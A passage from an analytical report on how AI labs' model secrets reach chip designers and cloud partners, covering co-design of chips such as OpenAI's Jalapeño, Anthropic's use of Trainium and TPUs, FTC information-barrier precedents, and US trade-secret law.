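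Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention no change about insiders or partners' machines. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Like version 3.0, it relies on regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic argues that its safeguards are sufficient, and it provides for outside review of these reports. A reviewer could ask how many employees at each cloud company are authorised to access Claude's weights, a number that neither Clinton nor Karnofsky gave.

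## What chip designers learn about a model

A company can learn a good deal about a model without having a copy of it. To design a chip that runs the model quickly, engineers need to know how much data it moves, in what order, and how soon its answers have to arrive. These requirements partly describe models the lab hasn't built yet, because a chip takes years to design and make. FTC staff found that cloud partners and labs treat such joint design work as confidential.

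OpenAI (2026) says its "roadmap of models, kernels, serving systems, and product needs" informed the design of Jalapeño, its inference chip. How much of such a roadmap another company sees depends on how the companies divide the work.

### From a workload description to a working chip

A custom chip project starts with a workload description. The lab lists the operations that take the most time, the sizes of the tables of numbers they multiply, the typical length of prompts and answers, and the speed and cost it wants. It can give ranges instead of exact figures, describe an invented model with similar proportions, or point to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. But a stand-in resembles today's models, and the designer also needs to know what will change. If the lab asks for ten times as much memory for stored conversations, the designer can infer that it is planning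 for much longer conversations, whichever model it used as an example.

The designer then builds a simulator, software that estimates how long each operation would take on a chip that hasn't been built. The simulator needs a trace, which is a list of the operations in order, with their sizes and the data each one reads. The lab can leave out the model's weights, because a chip multiplies random numbers about as quickly as learned ones. But an exact trace reveals the number of layers, their sizes and much of how they connect. To avoid this, the lab can alter the sizes slightly, or run the simulator itself and return only the timings.

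Random numbers are a poor substitute for the real model in two kinds of test. The first measures how unevenly a model uses its sub-networks. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks (the "experts"), and real text uses some experts more than others. The second measures whether, and by how much, the model's answers get worse when each weight is stored in four bits to save memory. The lab can run both tests privately and tell the designer only how uneven the expert use is and which number format works.

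Next the designer decides how much memory each chip gets, how fast the chip can read it and how much data the chips can exchange. The designer needs only a few totals from the lab for this. The lab can inflate them to hide its true needs, but it then pays for the extra capacity in every chip. Outsiders can sometimes infer from the finished design what kind of model a chip is meant to run. Jalapeño's network reserves less bandwidth for traffic between experts than for traffic between chips that split a single calculation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). OpenAI therefore expects to serve mixtures of experts, which is already publicly known because it has published the weights of one.

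The lab's low-level code can reveal much more. Kernels are the programs that carry out a model's operations on a chip, and a fast kernel is written to fit the model's exact layer sizes, number format and order of operations. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a kernel on Jalapeño contains the entire inference loop, and programmers can tune it by hand in something close to the chip's machine language. Anyone who reads the kernels for an unreleased model therefore has a good description of its architecture. The chip designer can develop its tools on public models while the lab writes its kernels in private, but when one of those kernels runs slowly, the designer's engineers will struggle to help without seeing it.

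Once the design is complete, the designer sends it to a manufacturer, a step known as tape-out, and receives the first chips some months later. Artificial test data will expose most broken circuits. Running a real model tests the whole system better, but it puts the model's weights on a machine in the lab testing the chip. OpenAI ran GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on early samples of its Jalapeño chip. Tom's Hardware reports that working chips are in OpenAI's own labs, so Broadcom, its partner on the chip, may never have needed a copy of the weights.

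During tuning, engineers compare measured speeds with the simulator's predictions and rewrite whatever runs slower than predicted. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* reports that a revised version of Jalapeño delivered up to 25% more performance per watt than the first samples. Public models are also useful for tuning. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers got three of them running fast within two months, but that the chip's advantage over Nvidia's systems was larger on OpenAI's own frontier models. Results on public models therefore don't fully predict results on private ones, and a lab that shares only stand-ins for its private models may end up with a slower chip.

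### An illustrative calculation of a model's size

Suppose a designer knows that a chip must read 8 terabytes of memory a second and complete 50 steps a second. These figures don't describe a real product.

A model writes its answer token by token, and in the simplest case each step produces one token. At each step the chip must read the active weights, which are the ones that token uses, and the stored context, a record of the conversation so far. The speed of this phase depends mainly on memory bandwidth. The bytes read per step can't exceed the bandwidth divided by the number of steps per second:

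*wP + K ≤ nB / s*

where *P* is the number of parameters read in a step, *w* is the number of bytes per parameter, *K* is the stored context in bytes, *n* is the number of chips that share the model, *B* is the bandwidth of each chip and *s* is the number of steps per second. For a single chip the limit is

*8,000 GB per second ÷ 50 steps per second = 160 GB per step*

At one byte per parameter, the model can have at most 160 billion active parameters. If the stored context takes up 40 GB, the limit falls to 120 billion. The real model could be much smaller, since the lab may have asked for spare capacity.

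Chips normally serve many users at once, in a batch, which makes the inference much weaker. With 100 users in each step, 50 steps a second produce 5,000 tokens a second. A designer who knows the total output but not the batch size can't work out the number of steps. In a mixture of experts, batching also changes which weights the chip reads. Different users' tokens use different experts, so the chip may read nearly the whole model at every step for a large batch. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 uses about 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so the weights read for one user and for a large batch could differ almost thirtyfold. The limit still holds, but it may be far above the number of parameters each token uses.

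Several chips can also divide the weights between them and read their parts at the same time. With eight chips, the limit rises to 1.28 trillion parameters.

Some models predict several tokens in one step and keep those that pass a check. If the lab wants 50 tokens a second for each user and keeps 2.5 tokens per step on average, the chip needs to run only 20 steps a second and can read 400 GB in each step.

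| Illustrative assumptions | Upper limit on active parameters |
|---|---|
| One chip, one byte per parameter, one token per step, no stored context | 160 billion |
| The same, with 40 GB of stored context | 120 billion |
| One chip, half a byte per parameter | 320 billion |
| One chip, 2.5 tokens per step | 400 billion |
| Eight chips, one byte per parameter | 1.28 trillion |
| Eight chips, half a byte per parameter, 2.5 tokens per step | 6.4 trillion |

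The highest limit is more than 50 times the lowest, so bandwidth and speed alone are a poor guide to a model's size.

This method can be checked against a model of known size because OpenAI tested its Jalapeño chip on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Each chip has 216 GB of memory and reads up to 15.4 terabytes a second. At the fastest setting, each user received 694 tokens a second. The tests used one token per step, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*, so each chip could read about 22 GB per step. The whole model takes up about 500 GB at four bits per parameter, so it needs at least three chips, which together could read about 67 GB per step. Kimi uses about 32 billion parameters, or 16 GB, for each token, so the estimate for three chips is about four times too high. If OpenAI used all 128 chips in a rack, the estimate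 would be more than 170 times too high.

A chip designer inside the project can estimate a model's properties much more accurately than an outsider working from published figures. The lab may already have told the designer the batch size, the number format and the number of chips, because the designer needs them to size the memory and the network. A designer who has an exact trace does not need to estimate the properties at all.

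### OpenAI's work with Broadcom, Microsoft and AMD

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips by the end of 2029. The companies had already worked together for more than 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI did the core design of the Jalapeño chip, while Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom also turned the design into a physical chip, which requires a detailed description of the circuits but not any model's weights.

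Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says secrecy is one reason to design chips in-house. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, he says that a lab can't co-design a chip well with a company that sells to everyone, because the models contain too much research IP. "It will get out there no matter how many NDAs you put in place," he says. Ho has an interest in defending an expensive project, but he is also admitting that OpenAI doesn't trust confidentiality agreements to protect its research. He also says Jalapeño is programmable and "not hard-coded for OpenAI models", so a competitor who took the chip apart would learn roughly what kinds of models OpenAI expects to run, but little about any particular one.

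Microsoft has far more access to OpenAI's chip work than an ordinary supplier would. In Dwarkesh Patel's transcript of his November 2025 interview with Satya Nadella, co-interviewer Dylan Patel asks how much of OpenAI's chip programme Microsoft can use. Nadella replied, "All of it," and named consumer hardware as the only exception. He added that Microsoft had given OpenAI some of its own IP "to bootstrap them", since the two companies had built supercomputers together. He said Microsoft would first build OpenAI's designs for OpenAI and then extend them.

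Nadella gave these answers in an interview and didn't quote the contract. If they are accurate, OpenAI's chip work could help a competitor run its models more cheaply. Nadella also said in the interview that Microsoft would develop its own chips in a "close loop" with its MAI models.

OpenAI had earlier helped Microsoft with its Maia chip, introduced in 2023. Sam Altman said at the launch that the chip would pave the way for more capable models and make them cheaper for customers, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026 and said it would run OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Microsoft probably learned little about the released models from this co-design, because it already had licensed copies to examine. Advance information about future models would have been more useful to it.

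AMD sells its AI chips to any lab that wants them, so it is the kind of supplier Ho described. AMD said in 2025 that OpenAI had given it feedback on the design of its upcoming chips. In October of that year, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of them. Neither company has published what OpenAI had to reveal about its models.

AMD has also shared its own secrets with OpenAI. In a later post on chip design, OpenAI reports that its model rewrote some of the code that describes the circuits of AMD's flagship graphics chip. The changes improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%, and AMD has already included some of them in a design it sent for manufacturing. OpenAI was designing its own chips when its model had access to AMD's code. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post which employees could see the code or what the company may keep.

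OpenAI said in August 2026 that it expected to have a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place by the end of the year and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). On 1 December The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*. The site would hold only 3% of the planned 10 gigawatts.

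### Anthropic's use of Trainium and TPUs

Anthropic announced in November 2024 that its engineers were writing kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips and working with Annapurna Labs on future versions. If Amazon's engineers can read those kernels, they can learn a lot about Claude's architecture. But Amazon appears to run Claude for its Bedrock customers, which already requires working inference code. The additional information Amazon gets from co-design is therefore mainly about what Anthropic plans next.

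*Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was using Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve customers and to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Trainium3SR*, a minor source, reports that the data centres behind Claude contain more than a million Trainium2 chips.

Amazon runs a competing model, Ergo, on the same family of chips. In December 2026 it introduced Trainium3SR, a companion chip for the phase in which a model generates its answer, and demonstrated it with Ergo. Amazon says Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with both chips (Hardwareluxx, *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, 2026).

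A full Trainium3SR system has 512 GB of very fast memory, enough for about a trillion parameters at four bits each. This does not show that Claude is about that size, because Amazon could have chosen the capacity for Ergo or because of cost, and a larger model could use several systems. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic's needs led to the new chip. Every lab wants faster memory for this phase, so Amazon could have decided to build it without any confidential information.

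Google designs its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), with Broadcom's help. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU systems from his company. Anthropic's later computing commitments to Google and Broadcom are many times larger. A customer that buys a finished chip needs to disclose less than one that helps design it, but Anthropic now buys enough to ask for changes in the next version. If it does, Google would learn what a competitor to Gemini expects to need.

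Anthropic is also exploring a chip of its own. According to *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026), it was in early talks in July 2026 and hadn't committed to a design. In August it confirmed that it was hiring a team to design chips and models together, but gave no timetable. NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers* puts the cost of designing an advanced chip at roughly half a billion dollars, which is small compared with Anthropic's computing commitments. With its own team, Anthropic could keep more of the early design work inside the company. But it plans to keep using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, whose engineers will still need to know something about its models.

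### Suppliers that serve several rivals

eWeek's *OpenAI Builds Its Own AI Chip in Latest Challenge to Nvidia* notes that Broadcom does custom design work for both Google and OpenAI. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic. OpenAI may soon depend on Google's chips too. In late October 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI intended to buy Google's TPUs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026). Google and OpenAI declined to comment. Engineers also carry experience between rivals, and Ho helped develop TPUs before he joined OpenAI.

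One lab's requirements can shape a product that another lab buys, even if nobody shares a document. Suppose a customer asks Broadcom for a much faster link between chips because its next models will have many more experts. Broadcom designs the link and, if the contract allows, offers it to a second customer a year later. The second customer gets a better chip and may guess that someone is planning such models, but doesn't learn who asked for the link or how the models work.

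Broadcom's engineers would know both. They might recommend to the second customer whatever worked for the first, and sincerely consider it ordinary engineering advice. This experience is also part of what labs pay for, since a custom design firm that could reuse nothing from earlier projects would be slower and more expensive. Broadcom's Tomahawk network chips, for example, connect Jalapeño systems but are a standard product that many companies buy.

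Broadcom's methods for keeping its AI customers' projects apart are not publicly known. OpenAI's announcements about Jalapeño do not mention separate teams or limits on which other projects Broadcom's engineers may join. Broadcom has experience with such limits, because the FTC required it to protect a customer's confidential information when it bought the network company Brocade. It also has a commercial reason to be careful, since a lab that suspected a leak could take its next chip to another company.

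Chip manufacturers also serve competing labs, but they need to know less about the models. A manufacturer receives the finished layout but not the workload description, and would find it hard to reconstruct a lab's plans from the layout. TSMC reportedly makes Jalapeño. In September 2026 the head of OpenAI's Korean business spoke of "joint production and research" with Samsung on next-generation chips. OpenAI then said it had announced no plans to manufacture through Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*. If OpenAI used Samsung and Anthropic's talks also succeeded, Samsung would hold chip designs from both labs.

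### How long the information stays useful

An advanced chip usually takes two to three years to get from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out. But OpenAI and Broadcom had begun working together by about April 2024, and OpenAI planned to start deploying the chip at the end of 2026, more than two and a half years later.

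A rival that learned a lab's requirements today might take years to get a new chip running in response. By then the lab could be on its next generation, and general-purpose chips would have improved too. Jalapeño already faces competition from newer general-purpose chips. OpenAI compared it with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but analysts at SemiAnalysis consider the newer Rubin chips a fairer comparison, because Nvidia was beginning to ship them when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

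The same rival could apply the information to its models much sooner. If a chip's requirements reveal that a lab is moving to longer contexts or more experts, another lab can test the idea in its next training run. Long lead times therefore protect a lab's hardware advantage better than its architecture.

They also make the information less reliable, because the lab has to forecast what its models will need. Plans for the hardware change as well. When Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025, it promised six times Trainium3's four-bit computing performance and four times its memory bandwidth. A year later, it had raised these targets to ten and five times, and the first systems weren't due until the second half of 2027, according to Hardwareluxx. A lab that is unsure of its own future models has good reason to ask for a flexible chip, and chip designers will learn less about any one model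 design from its requirements. Requirements for inference probably stay accurate longer than those for research, because Chen and Patel find that architectures change much more slowly in inference than in training.

Faster design would give chip designers more current information. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the stage used to take 18 months to two years but took nine months for Jalapeño, and he credits a talented team and AI tools. If the work gets faster still, a lab could wait to brief the designer until it had nearly settled a model's architecture. The designer would then receive a description of a real model instead of a forecast. OpenAI was already approaching tape-out on a second chip in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. HotHardware reports that this chip is due in 2028, with yearly updates after that. A supplier that receives new requirements every year can compare them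 with the previous set and see where the lab has changed its plans.

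## Information barriers between partners that compete

A chip designer that sees one lab's plans may also work for that lab's rivals, and a cloud company that runs a lab's model may be training a competing one. Either can promise to keep the lab's information away from employees who could use it against the lab. The rules and technical restrictions used to keep such a promise form an information barrier, which competition lawyers call a firewall.

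A detailed public design for such a barrier dates from 2017, when the FTC let Broadcom buy a competitor of one of its customers on condition that it restricted access to the customer's confidential information. The customer had to share its plans with a supplier that was about to become its competitor. Labs are in much the same position with their cloud partners.

### Deciding what to protect and who may see it

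Building a barrier starts with sorting the information. A useful test is whether knowing a fact would change a decision by the partner's competing team. The electricians who wire a data centre need to know how much power the lab's machines draw, but that figure would be of little use to a rival model team. The team would gain much more from learning that a promising training method had failed. Prices and customer numbers matter instead to the people who set the price of a competing product. A partner may therefore need several access lists, one for each kind of information.

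The partner then names the people on each list, which works better than naming departments because a department's membership changes with every hire. The engineers who handle the most sensitive material form a clean team, a small group that may see the lab's secrets but is barred from related competitive work. Everyone else uses systems that can't open the files, and access logs record who opens them.

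Executives are harder to place on one side of an information barrier. An executive has to approve a new data centre for the lab, and that executive may also oversee the partner's own models. A common solution is to give executives totals that don't identify any customer. This works when there are many customers, but not when there are two. If a report shows that two labs together need 900 megawatts next year, an executive who knows that one needs 300 can work out that the other needs 600. With a single lab, the total is that lab's figure. Because much of the demand for AI computing comes from a few labs, totals may hide very little.

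### Clean teams and clean rooms

Clean-room development does the opposite of a clean team. It keeps the people building a new product away from the secrets, so that the company can later prove they worked independently. Usually, one group studies an existing product and describes what it does. A reviewer then removes any protected material from the description. A second group, which has never seen the original, builds the new product from what remains. The company keeps dated records of everything the second group received.

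A lab's secrets need a stricter barrier, because describing what a model does can give away the secret. For example, "Store all the weights in four bits except those in the first layers" describes how a model works, but it may also be a discovery that took the lab months. A cloud company that has promised to keep such secrets confidential should therefore give its builders only public papers, the results of its own experiments and models it has a right to study.

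A company can have both a clean team that runs a lab's model and a clean room that builds the company's own model. An engineer can move from the clean room to the clean team at any time, but moving back is difficult because the engineer now knows things that the clean room is meant to keep out.

Microsoft AI's published record of how it developed MAI-Thinking-1 is part of the evidence a clean room would produce, but a clean room would also need a record of who had seen OpenAI's code. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's model division, could not have worked in a clean room if Semafor's sources were right that he had studied OpenAI's algorithms. Microsoft may not have needed a clean room, since its licence gave it a right to OpenAI's methods.

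### Broadcom's barrier around Cisco's chips

Fibre channel switches connect servers to storage in data centres. In 2017 only Brocade and Cisco competed in the worldwide market for them, according to the FTC. The most expensive and complex part of each switch is a custom chip. Broadcom worked with Cisco on this chip, so it knew a great deal about Cisco's future switches.

Broadcom had agreed to buy Brocade for $5.9 billion, including debt. The FTC explained in its *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* that Broadcom could misuse Cisco's information to weaken Cisco as a competitor. It also feared that the information would help the two remaining sellers coordinate, which could raise prices.

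The FTC's *Decision and Order* set the rules for an information barrier around the Broadcom group that designed and sold these chips for Cisco. A confidential appendix listed the people and positions with access. Each person had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a statement that they had received the order and would follow it. They also had to take reasonable steps to make sure their staff followed it.

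The group had to work in a different building from the Brocade employees who developed competing chips and switches or, if no other building was available, in a separate, secure part of the same one. It also had to have a locked room for Cisco's hardware and a computer system that only authorised people could use. Cleaners, secretaries and IT staff could enter if their duties required it and they had no responsibility for Brocade's competing products.

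Broadcom could use Cisco's confidential information only to design, make and sell fibre channel chips for Cisco. The FTC defined that information broadly, to include product plans, expected customer requirements and release dates, as well as any notes based even partly on them. However, the FTC left shared components out of its definition of the chips. If Broadcom used a circuit design across its custom chips and hadn't developed it solely for fibre channel, its engineers could keep working on that design for all customers. This exception allowed a custom chip business to function, but one customer's needs could still influence a shared component that the customer's competitors later bought.

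Anyone who had seen Cisco's information and left the group had to wait 12 months before working on Brocade's competing products. The FTC exempted from this wait the head of Broadcom's custom chip division and corporate officers who also supervised its other custom chips. They still had to obey the limit on how Broadcom could use the information, but the FTC relied on them to keep what they knew about Cisco out of their other decisions.

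An outside monitor was to check all this for five years, which the FTC could extend to ten. The monitor could question employees, inspect buildings, read records and hire experts. Broadcom paid for the monitor and the experts, and could object to the FTC's choice of monitor if it had good reason, but the monitor had a legal duty to act for the FTC. The monitor had to report after 30 days, then every six months for two years, and then once a year. Broadcom could ask the monitor to sign a confidentiality agreement, but not one that kept information from the FTC.

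The order also made any breach of Broadcom's existing confidentiality agreements with Cisco a breach of the order itself, so Cisco no longer had to rely only on its own lawyers to enforce them.

The FTC wrote these documents before the barrier had operated for long, so they are good evidence of how to design a barrier but not of whether this one worked. The FTC had alleged a risk of misuse, not an actual leak, and Broadcom settled without admitting it had broken the law. The order covers only information about fibre channel products, so it doesn't protect Broadcom's AI customers. The monitor's normal term had probably ended before Broadcom began working with OpenAI.

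### Nvidia's proposed barrier at Arm

Nvidia proposed a much larger information barrier when it tried to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion. Arm licenses processor designs to many companies, including Nvidia's rivals, and doesn't sell finished chips. Its customers give Arm confidential details of their products because they need its help to design, test and debug them.

The FTC sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm. It objected mainly that Nvidia would control technology its rivals depended on, but also that Nvidia would gain access to those rivals' secrets. The agency expected the purchase to cause "a critical loss of trust in Arm". An information barrier can therefore fail even if nothing leaks, because a customer that doubts the barrier may describe its problems too vaguely for Arm's engineers to solve them.

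Britain's CMA (2021) had already rejected one version of Nvidia's barrier in July. Nvidia had offered to honour Arm's confidentiality agreements and let customers sign new ones restricting their information to named staff and stated purposes. An outside trustee would monitor the arrangement. The commitments would last five years, which the CMA thought "manifestly" too short for an industry with long development cycles.

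The CMA also doubted that the agreements would protect the information even while they lasted. Arm's staff might work with other divisions or move to them, "applying their experience from working on other competitors' products". It didn't think a trustee would solve this, because a trustee would depend on Arm's customers to report suspected breaches. A customer would have to notice the misuse from outside, find evidence of it and spend time and money pursuing it. The trustee might also struggle to understand the technical details.

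Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021), their reply to the FTC, describes a stronger barrier. An independent entity would handle all licensing of Arm's designs outside China. It would give Nvidia only anonymised or aggregated information about customers, and Nvidia would take no part in their negotiations. The companies argued that the FTC had overstated how much confidential information customers shared with Arm. Nvidia later gave up its purchase of Arm, as the FTC's *Statement Regarding Termination of Nvidia Corp.'s Attempted Acquisition of Arm Ltd* confirms, so the barrier was never tested.

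The Brocade and Arm cases differ too much to show that regulators had lost confidence in barriers by 2021. Misuse of Cisco's information was the only concern in the Brocade case, and it involved one customer and one kind of product. In the Arm case, even a perfect barrier would have left Nvidia in control of technology its rivals needed. The CMA was also at an early stage of its Arm review, when it accepts a remedy only if there is no material doubt that it will work. Its criticism was a prediction, although the point about staff who change jobs applies to any barrier.

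Neither case can show how often barriers work. Misuse of remembered knowledge is hard to detect, so a low number of known breaches would be weak evidence that barriers work.

### An engineer who changes teams

Suppose an engineer at a cloud company has spent a year making a lab's model run faster on the company's chips. The contract lets the company serve the model but not use what it learns for its own models. The company's own model team is short of people who can do this work and asks her to join. The company has an information barrier like Broadcom's.

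When a member of the clean team leaves it, she loses access to the lab's files that day. The separate computer system stops her from taking the lab's code, and the logs would show if she had copied an unusual number of documents in her last week. These measures work well against copying, but she still takes what she remembers with her, and she is free to use some of it.

| What she remembers | May she use it for the company's own model? | Value to the new team after a 12-month wait |
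|---|---|---|
| How to write fast code for the company's chips | Yes, if it is general skill | Still high, with little harm to the lab |
| The layer sizes of the lab's current model | No, unless they become public | Probably low, if the lab has replaced the model |
| The lab's plan for much longer conversations in its next model | No, unless it becomes public | Low, if the model has come out |
| Which layers give worse answers at four bits per weight | No | Moderate, if the new team's model has a similar design |
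| A promising shortcut that failed on long documents | No | Probably high |

The first row is less clear-cut than it looks, because she learned some of her general skill by working on the lab's model and may not be able to tell which lessons are about chips and which are about that model. A reviewer could help by going through examples with her before she moves, but would have to see the lab's secrets.

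The purpose limit bars her from using the last four items. If she moves immediately, a colleague may suggest trying the same shortcut six months later. Replying that it probably isn't worth the time would break the rule, even if she doesn't remember where she learned this. If she leaves the meeting instead, her colleagues may guess why. The logs wouldn't record her reply or her leaving, so a monitor would learn of either only if somebody in the room reported it.

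A 12-month wait would help with some of these items more than others. If a piece of information loses half its value every *h* months, the share that remains after a wait of *T* months is

*V = 2^(−T/h)*

No single waiting period suits both plans and methods, because they can lose value at different rates. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the lab's product plan loses half its value every four months, while the lesson about the failed shortcut loses half its value every three years. After a year, the plan would retain 12.5% of its value and the lesson about 79%. The lesson would take nine years to fall to 12.5%.

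The company would also have to find her other work for that year. She could work on data-centre networks or tune the models of customers who don't compete with the lab. Both would use her skills, but not where the company needs them most. If a year is too long for the company to wait, it will be tempted to have her develop models under another job title. The rule should therefore describe the work it bars, such as choosing an architecture or a training method, rather than rely on the name of the team.

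After the wait, a careful manager could still give her tasks where what she still knows matters least. For example, it would be fairly safe to have her build tools to check training data, but not to have her decide which weights to store in four bits.

The monitor might not hear about the move in advance. Under the Brocade order, Broadcom had to notify the monitor before replacing the people named in the appendix, but could replace their subordinates as it normally would. A lab should ask for advance notice whenever anyone is leaving the clean team for a competing project, so that it can object while a different assignment is still possible.

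An executive who supervises both teams weakens all of these rules. The executive may choose an engineer for transfer because of what she knows about the lab and never say so. Aggregated reports don't prevent this, because the executive only needs to know who worked on which model. One remedy is to require someone outside both teams, such as a compliance officer, to approve the transfer.

### What the AI partners have disclosed

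FTC staff describe how the partners exchange employees and technology, but mention no barrier between the partners' cloud and model teams. The contracts might contain one, since FTC staff blacked out or summarised most of the terms. Their report does show that information reached the companies' boards. One cloud partner's board meeting notes recorded that it had received early access to hardware innovations through its partnership, and another document described a partner's revenue forecasts to a board. Directors have good reason to read both, but they may also have to approve spending on a competing model.

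OpenAI's and Microsoft's public summaries of their October 2025 agreement don't mention an information barrier. A barrier is useful only when the contract forbids some uses of the information. Microsoft could apparently use much of OpenAI's technology in its own AGI work, so a barrier around that technology would have made little sense.

The wind-down of research transfers in 2026 may have changed this. If Microsoft now receives OpenAI's frontier methods only when it needs them to sell OpenAI's models, OpenAI has a reason to keep those methods from Suleyman's team. It is unclear whether OpenAI can insist on this, since Microsoft's October rights may still apply.

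The separate accounts that Amazon has described for Bedrock keep Anthropic from accessing Amazon's customers' data, but they don't show whether the people building Ergo, Amazon's competing model, can see what the Bedrock team may learn from running Claude. A barrier between those two Amazon teams matters more to Anthropic. It is also unclear how Google separates the engineers who support Anthropic from those who work on Gemini.

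Broadcom is the only company here with a published barrier, which it built for Cisco. It could offer OpenAI and Google similar terms without waiting for a regulator to require them, and may already have done so privately. A private barrier would not be backed by the FTC's power to punish a breach, but the labs could write penalties into the contract and appoint their own monitor.

### What a barrier is worth

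The objection about executives is strongest for plans and prices, because a chief executive who approves both a lab's data centre and a competing model will inevitably know something about the lab's future. It is weaker for training recipes, because a chief executive can approve a budget without reading one. A partner can keep the recipe inside the clean team and tell executives only the cost, the delivery date and the main risks. Some of that information will still help the partner compete, so a lab should treat anything it tells a partner's leadership as known to the whole company.

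Knowledge that engineers remember is harder to control, since no rule can make them forget it, but a barrier can limit how many of them learn it. If 30 people know why a training method failed, the partner can keep track of where they work, which it could not do for 2,000. A short list of people who knew also makes it easier to investigate a suspicious resemblance between two models, and it may matter to a court deciding who is liable.

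The third objection is that strict separation defeats the purpose of working together. A partner that has to request permission for every document will be late to fix a slow model. This is a good argument against a barrier between the lab's and the partner's engineers on the same project, but a weaker one against a barrier around the whole project. Under the FTC's order, Broadcom's authorised engineers could keep working with Cisco's designs every day, but they could not work with the Brocade teams that competed with Cisco.

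A barrier around the project still slows some engineering work. While tuning a lab's model, the clean team may find a fault in the cloud company's own software that slows down every customer. Keeping the repair secret would help nobody, including the lab. The team could describe the fault without mentioning the model, and a reviewer could check the description before it left the group. For a simple bug, this might take an hour. But if the fault appears only with an unusual layer design, describing it could reveal the design, so the company would have to ask the lab before repairing it for everyone else.

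## Trade secret law when the secret has been shared

When an information barrier fails, a lab can sue its partner for breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation, or both. A contract binds only the companies that signed it, but trade secret law also lets the lab sue outsiders, such as a start-up that hires the partner's engineer and knows where her notes came from. Trade secret law protects only information that is still secret, though, so a lab that has shared its methods must show that it shared them carefully.

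The main US federal trade secret statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). Most states have similar laws based on a common model, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act.

### What a lab would have to prove

Information must pass two tests to count as a trade secret under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA, text on GovInfo). The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. A lab can share a secret with a cloud company, a chip designer and a hundred contractors without losing protection, as long as all of them have a duty to keep it secret.

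The lab must then prove misappropriation, which means either acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or using or disclosing it without consent. Between partners, unauthorized use matters more than improper acquisition, because their engineers usually get the information properly. The definition reproduced in GovInfo (2021) covers anyone who received a secret under a duty to keep it confidential or "limit the use" of it. A cloud company that promised to use a lab's code only to serve customers could therefore misappropriate the code by using it for something else, even if it never disclosed the code to anyone.

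In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made trade secret claims harder to win. A jury had awarded Comet Technologies $40 million after three of its engineers left for a competitor, XP Power. Judge Hamilton's majority opinion in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial, over a dissent by Judge Bumatay. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets were readily ascertainable, when the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) required Comet to prove that they weren't, as National Law Review's *$40 Million Trade Secrets Award Vacated Due To Trial Court Error* explains. Comet also lost the permanent injunction and the more than $17 million in legal fees it had been awarded.

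The table applies these tests to four things a lab might share.

| Item | Secrecy | Economic value | Reasonable measures | Misappropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | Strong: nobody can work out the exact numbers from the model's answers | The holder can run the model without paying the lab | Fairly easy to show, because a lab can log who opens the file | Fairly easy to prove if the lab can compare the two files |
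| Architecture | Partial: the standard parts are public | A more efficient design cuts costs | Harder, because cloud and chip engineers need to know parts of it | Hard to prove, because both companies read the same papers |
| Training recipe | Strong for details such as data proportions, weak for the general approach | Can last for several generations of models | Harder, because engineers pass on much of it in conversation | Hard to prove without the partner's internal records |
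| Failed experiments | Often strong, because labs publish few of them | Saves a rival time and computing power | Hard to show if nobody wrote the lesson down | Very hard to prove, because avoiding a mistake leaves no trace |

Weights are the strongest trade secret claim because two companies that train separately will never arrive at the same trillion numbers. Even if a partner fine-tunes a copy, most of the numbers normally stay close to the originals. The Comet ruling affects architecture most. If a competitor publishes a similar design, the lab must show that its own version still contains something others couldn't easily find out.

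The results of failed experiments can also be trade secrets. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act gives the example of long and expensive research that proves a process will not work.

### How EU law differs

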